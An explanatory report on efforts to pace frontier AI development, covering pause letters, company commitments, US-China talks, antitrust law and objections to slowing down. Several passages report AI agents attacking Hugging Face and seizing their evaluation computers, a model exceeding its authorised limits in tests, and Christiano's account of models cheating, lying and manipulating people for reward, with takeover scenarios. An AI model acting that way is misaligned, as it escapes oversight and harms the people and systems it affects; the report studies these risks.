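| March 2023 | Open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk | Nothing | A way to check the pause |
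| October 2025 | Statement asking for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Scientists and public figures of left and right | Nothing | Any means of enforcement |
| July 2026 | Statement asking for tools to control the pace | 1,386 employees of frontier companies | Nothing | Any promise to slow down |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei's first essay | Anthropic, with support from the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind | Promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators | A commitment to any particular pace |
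| 25 September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | A promise to talk and to set up the channel | Limits on training or research |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Public promises that no court can enforce | The pace of development, and foreign companies |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei's second essay | Anthropic | Its own promises, which it can withdraw | Its rivals, unless Congress acts |

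### What the signatures are worth

No leading developer stopped training after the 2023 letter, and that July Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. The 2025 statement had unusually broad support, from the Nobel Prize-winning AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon, but no head of a frontier developer signed it.

In the next statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), AI company employees including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing such tools before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort would work only if it was international,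 and that doing it badly could make things worse.

Amodei went further in September, when he asked companies in democratic countries to agree on limits. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Endorsing it required little of them, because the only binding step was Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators.

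Washington called its talks with Beijing a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while Beijing called them an "AI Dialogue", according to the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, ahead of the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release.

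Presidents Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). These are useful principles, but neither country gave up anything it was known to want, and the military principle would be very hard for inspectors to check.

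The Associated Press reported that six companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee in the White House accord. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but thinks voluntary promises are too weak, because one company that breaks them can put the public at risk.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes two very different federal proposals. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. In October, the industry drafted a bill that would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. The article quotes Charlie Bullock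 of the research group LawAI, who says the industry draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported. In his second essay, Amodei asks for much stronger government powers, including the power to block the training of a model.

### What the companies have done

Companies have stopped work several times, usually after something went wrong. OpenAI paused one kind of training and its work on the Astra model after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of the next version, planned for October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

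Anthropic has postponed its next model by six weeks, and Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay. The company has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. Yet METR had found earlier in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post mocking Amodei's plan.

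Amodei calls a six-week postponement "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the postponement would use up half its lead. Lifland estimates, though, that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A company acting alone gives up a lot for very little safety, which is a good argument for a common rule and a reason not to expect many more voluntary postponements.

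Investors add to the pressure. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week after the chief executives called for restraint, while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. But Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. The advantage of his approach is that companies delay only models in which somebody has found a fault, and rivals don't have to agree on anything. It works less well if the danger comes from the speed of the whole field, because there may be no single model that looks bad enough to delay. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, thinks a good future probably requires the whole industry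 to take a very different path from its default one, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### Disagreement about whether an explosion is near

Anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion is far off has less reason to accept restraint. The economist Noah Smith summarises the dispute in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published on Noahpinion. On the sceptical side, Garicano and Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

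The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026, by his account, one solved a famous open problem in 88 hours. He expects a similar jump in AI research because a persistent system can find many easy improvements that people have missed.

Patel's comparison fits the parts of research where results are quick to check. A computer can often verify a proof with little compute, but a developer may need a large training run to learn whether an idea works, so compute for experiments could still be in short supply despite success in mathematics. The sceptics' case has also weakened. In September Naam could argue that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, but METR has since found an acceleration at one leading company.

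Both sides might accept a conditional rule, such as strict limits that apply only if independent measurements show that the pace of progress has tripled. Sceptics expect the limits never to take effect, so they would see little to lose by signing.

In the earlier projection, the pace triples after about four doublings of software quality, roughly 12 months after full automation, and reaches ten times its old level less than five months later. The parties would therefore have to build the means of enforcing the limits before they knew whether they would need them.

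Amodei also has a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on runaway growth. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Someone who expects only steady progress could still accept this danger, though they might expect it later.

### Christiano's case for slowing down now

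In the 2026 Hinton Lectures, Christiano made the fullest recent case for an immediate slowdown. He helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, and he sits on the OpenAI Foundation committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, though he was speaking only for himself.

Christiano starts from behaviour researchers have already observed. Developers reward models for high scores, and the models increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. In the Hugging Face incident, agents took over the computers running their evaluation. Christiano thinks this followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and did not aim for complete control.

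He expects AI to speed up its own development greatly within the next year or two. This could produce billions of agents that think much faster than people and outperform the best humans at almost everything. He sees a high risk of a takeover within three years, and some risk within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, it would be a mistake to wait for a clear takeover attempt, because the security needed to defeat one takes time to build.

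The observed cheating is the strongest part of Christiano's case, since people can accept it whatever they think about an explosion. The step from cheating to takeover is weaker. A system that wants a high score has an obvious reason to break into the program that grades it, but it has a reason to overpower people only if they could keep it from getting that score. Christiano acknowledges that no quantitative model or record of similar events supports a particular probability, and that other people might say 10 or 90 per cent.

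Further experiments could help to settle this. His case would be weaker if cheating became rarer as training improved, even in tests that the models could not recognise as tests. If the models only became better at hiding their cheating, that would strengthen his case and make the companies' own safety results harder to trust.

### Fear of handing the lead to a rival

Anthropic itself has made a strong version of this objection. It argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules for it, and that they should not throw away their large advantage in compute. Bessent adds that an American lead is the best defence against Chinese models that people are already using in cyberattacks. Trump said after Shenzhen that the two countries could work together on safeguards but that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China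 visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). (SI, for "super intelligence", is his preferred name for AI.)

If Trump is right about the prize, a small lead is very valuable, and caution could make the United States less secure. But a country would not win the prize by building a system that escapes its developer's control. The Toda Peace Institute makes a related point against Amodei's preference for a coalition of democracies. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten members and non-members alike, so rules that cover only friendly countries would leave much of the danger in place.

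The objection is also weaker against a short slowdown than a long one. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown that lasts for years needs China's agreement.

China has its own reasons for caution. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. To China, an equal slowdown while American chip restrictions remain could mean agreeing to stay in second place. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington issued restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, which Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed.

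Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety and to tighten restrictions on chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centres. The two aims partly conflict. A longer American lead makes it safer for the United States to slow down but leaves China with less reason to sign an agreement, unless the United States offers something in return.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Jensen Huang has resigned as head of Nvidia. Huang argued in 2025 that export controls had failed because they pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia had an obvious interest in selling to China, but Trump now concedes that China will make its own chips if America refuses to supply them. Bessent replies that Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind.

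Both could be right, because the controls may preserve the lead for some years and then stop working. If so, the threat of cutting off chips, one of the few penalties available against a state that breaks an agreement, gives negotiators more leverage now than it will later.

### Distrust of secret cheating

A government that agrees to slow down will worry that its rival is continuing in secret. Software research is easy to hide, and even cooperative companies have been reluctant to show everything. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. It adds that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California law and keeps a separate policy for its own use.

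The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing is also weak because a country can report only what it knows. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. A hotline would have carried no warning from OpenAI's side during those days, however honest the company was.

This is a reason to build better tools before relying on a broad agreement, which is what the July signatories asked for. Governments could still make narrower agreements in the meantime. They can already look for large data centres and interview staff, so they could start with a limit on very large training runs and add rules on research as the tools improve.

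### Fear of entrenched companies and governments

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, raises two concerns about AI regulation, according to Freedom Bunker. The first is that large companies, which can afford many lawyers, may write rules that keep new competitors out. The second is that Amodei says a lot about making AI trustworthy but, in Le Pogam's view, nothing about making the officials who could shut it down trustworthy.

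Small companies worry about fixed compliance costs because these take a larger share of their revenue. A cost of $20 million a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million, but only 0.04 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Exempting companies that train only small models would protect most newcomers, but not those that want to compete at the frontier, where competition would matter most.

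A strict regulator harms small companies, and a weak one may help the largest companies just as much. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, warn in the Common Dreams report that regulators who can't reliably judge a model's dangers may end up endorsing careless companies.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. Both provisions would make it harder for the industry to use a federal law as protection. Bullock doubts that Anthropic will fight for them and suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes to see whether the company supports it. Its response would give critics much better evidence than another essay would.

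The danger from governments is harder to remove, because an agency that can stop dangerous models can also stop any model for political reasons. Courts could review its orders quickly, and each order could expire unless the agency justified it again. These safeguards would add to the control lag, so the agency would need the power to impose a short halt first and defend it afterwards.

### Antitrust law

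American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and an agreement to slow innovation can look like such an agreement. Holland & Knight explains that existing exceptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's company, also known as xAI) and Google, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

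The lawsuit is a problem for conditional promises, which otherwise suit this situation well. If one chief executive says publicly that he will slow down when his rivals do, and they reply that they will too, a court might treat the exchange as an agreement.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports similar doubts from current and former officials. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law already permits genuine collaboration on safety. The division's current head has offered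 to meet any frontier developer that has a concrete concern.

The officials are persuasive about sharing test methods or warnings of attacks. Government guidance issued in 2014 allowed companies to share similar cybersecurity information. But according to Mondaq, that guidance does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Kanter's first point does not solve the main problem either, because a company can make its own product safe and still have to hurry when its rivals do.

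Congress could avoid most of the difficulty by imposing the limit itself. A company that obeys a law requiring a 60-day wait has not made an agreement with its competitors, and it needs no general permission to discuss its plans with them. The law would also bind companies that would not join a voluntary pact.

### The cost of delayed benefits

Besides delaying new treatments, a slowdown could hurt the wider economy. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could account for as much as 2.5 per cent of US output next year.

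By the rough calculation given earlier, a two-year delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.15 percentage points. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* describes a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 per cent. Hinton puts it at 10 to 20 per cent. Even if the risk is only 5 per cent, the delay would have to remove about a thirtieth of it.

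So people can disagree about whether the risk is 5 or 50 per cent and still agree on the delay, provided they think the extra time would make AI safer. They may also disagree about whom to protect. Someone with a fatal illness could accept every figure in the calculation and still object to giving up a likely cure to reduce a risk to everyone else. No experiment can settle that disagreement, but good rules can reduce it by restricting the use of new models in AI research before their use in medicine. Anthropic's hold on general releases has the opposite effect, since its customers must wait while its own researchers can use a new model after 14 days.

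### The claim that slowing down is futile

Martin finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually invent any technology that is possible. Noah Smith increasingly doubts that people should be debating whether AI will soon improve itself and whether to slow it down.

Some arithmetic supports the fatalists. In the earlier projection, software quality grows 512-fold within 17 months of full automation. If each doubling kept taking 4.5 months, the same growth would take about 40 months. Preventing the acceleration would therefore delay the most powerful systems by about two years, and people would still have to deal with them.

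Two years can matter a great deal, however. With steady growth, a response that takes 24 months would arrive after a 40-fold increase instead of the full 512-fold. Slowing down is futile only if nobody uses the time or if the measures are too weak to provide it. The second is a serious criticism of present proposals. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI says that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, and Lifland's estimate of a few months' delay also suggests that the measures are too weak.

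### Which obstacles could be removed

| Obstacle | Main source of disagreement | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an explosion is near | Evidence | Regular figures from every frontier developer on pace, staff and compute |
| Fear of a rival's lead | Conflicting interests | Concessions to the follower, and better estimates of the gap |
| Secret cheating | Verification | Tested equipment and protected access for inspectors |
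| Entrenched companies or governments | Interests and values | Liability, court review and orders that expire |
| Antitrust law | The law as it stands | A limit that Congress imposes |
| Delayed benefits | Values, and evidence about the risk | Rules aimed at AI research, not at medical and other uses |
| Futility | Evidence | Proof that researchers can turn extra time into safer models |

Antitrust law should be the easiest obstacle to remove, because one legislature can do it. That legislature has not yet passed any limit, though. Evidence about an explosion should improve during 2027 as more models appear, but companies hold most of it and have commercial reasons to keep it private. If they won't publish it, a regulator could collect it confidentially.

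Even if the United States and China come to agree about the danger, they will still be in conflict over how to divide the advantages of leadership, and the leader will still want more than an equal share. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Neither is likely to accept a limit on training there, but they could begin joint trials of the equipment needed to verify such a limit. The trials would cost little and would not require either side to slow down first.
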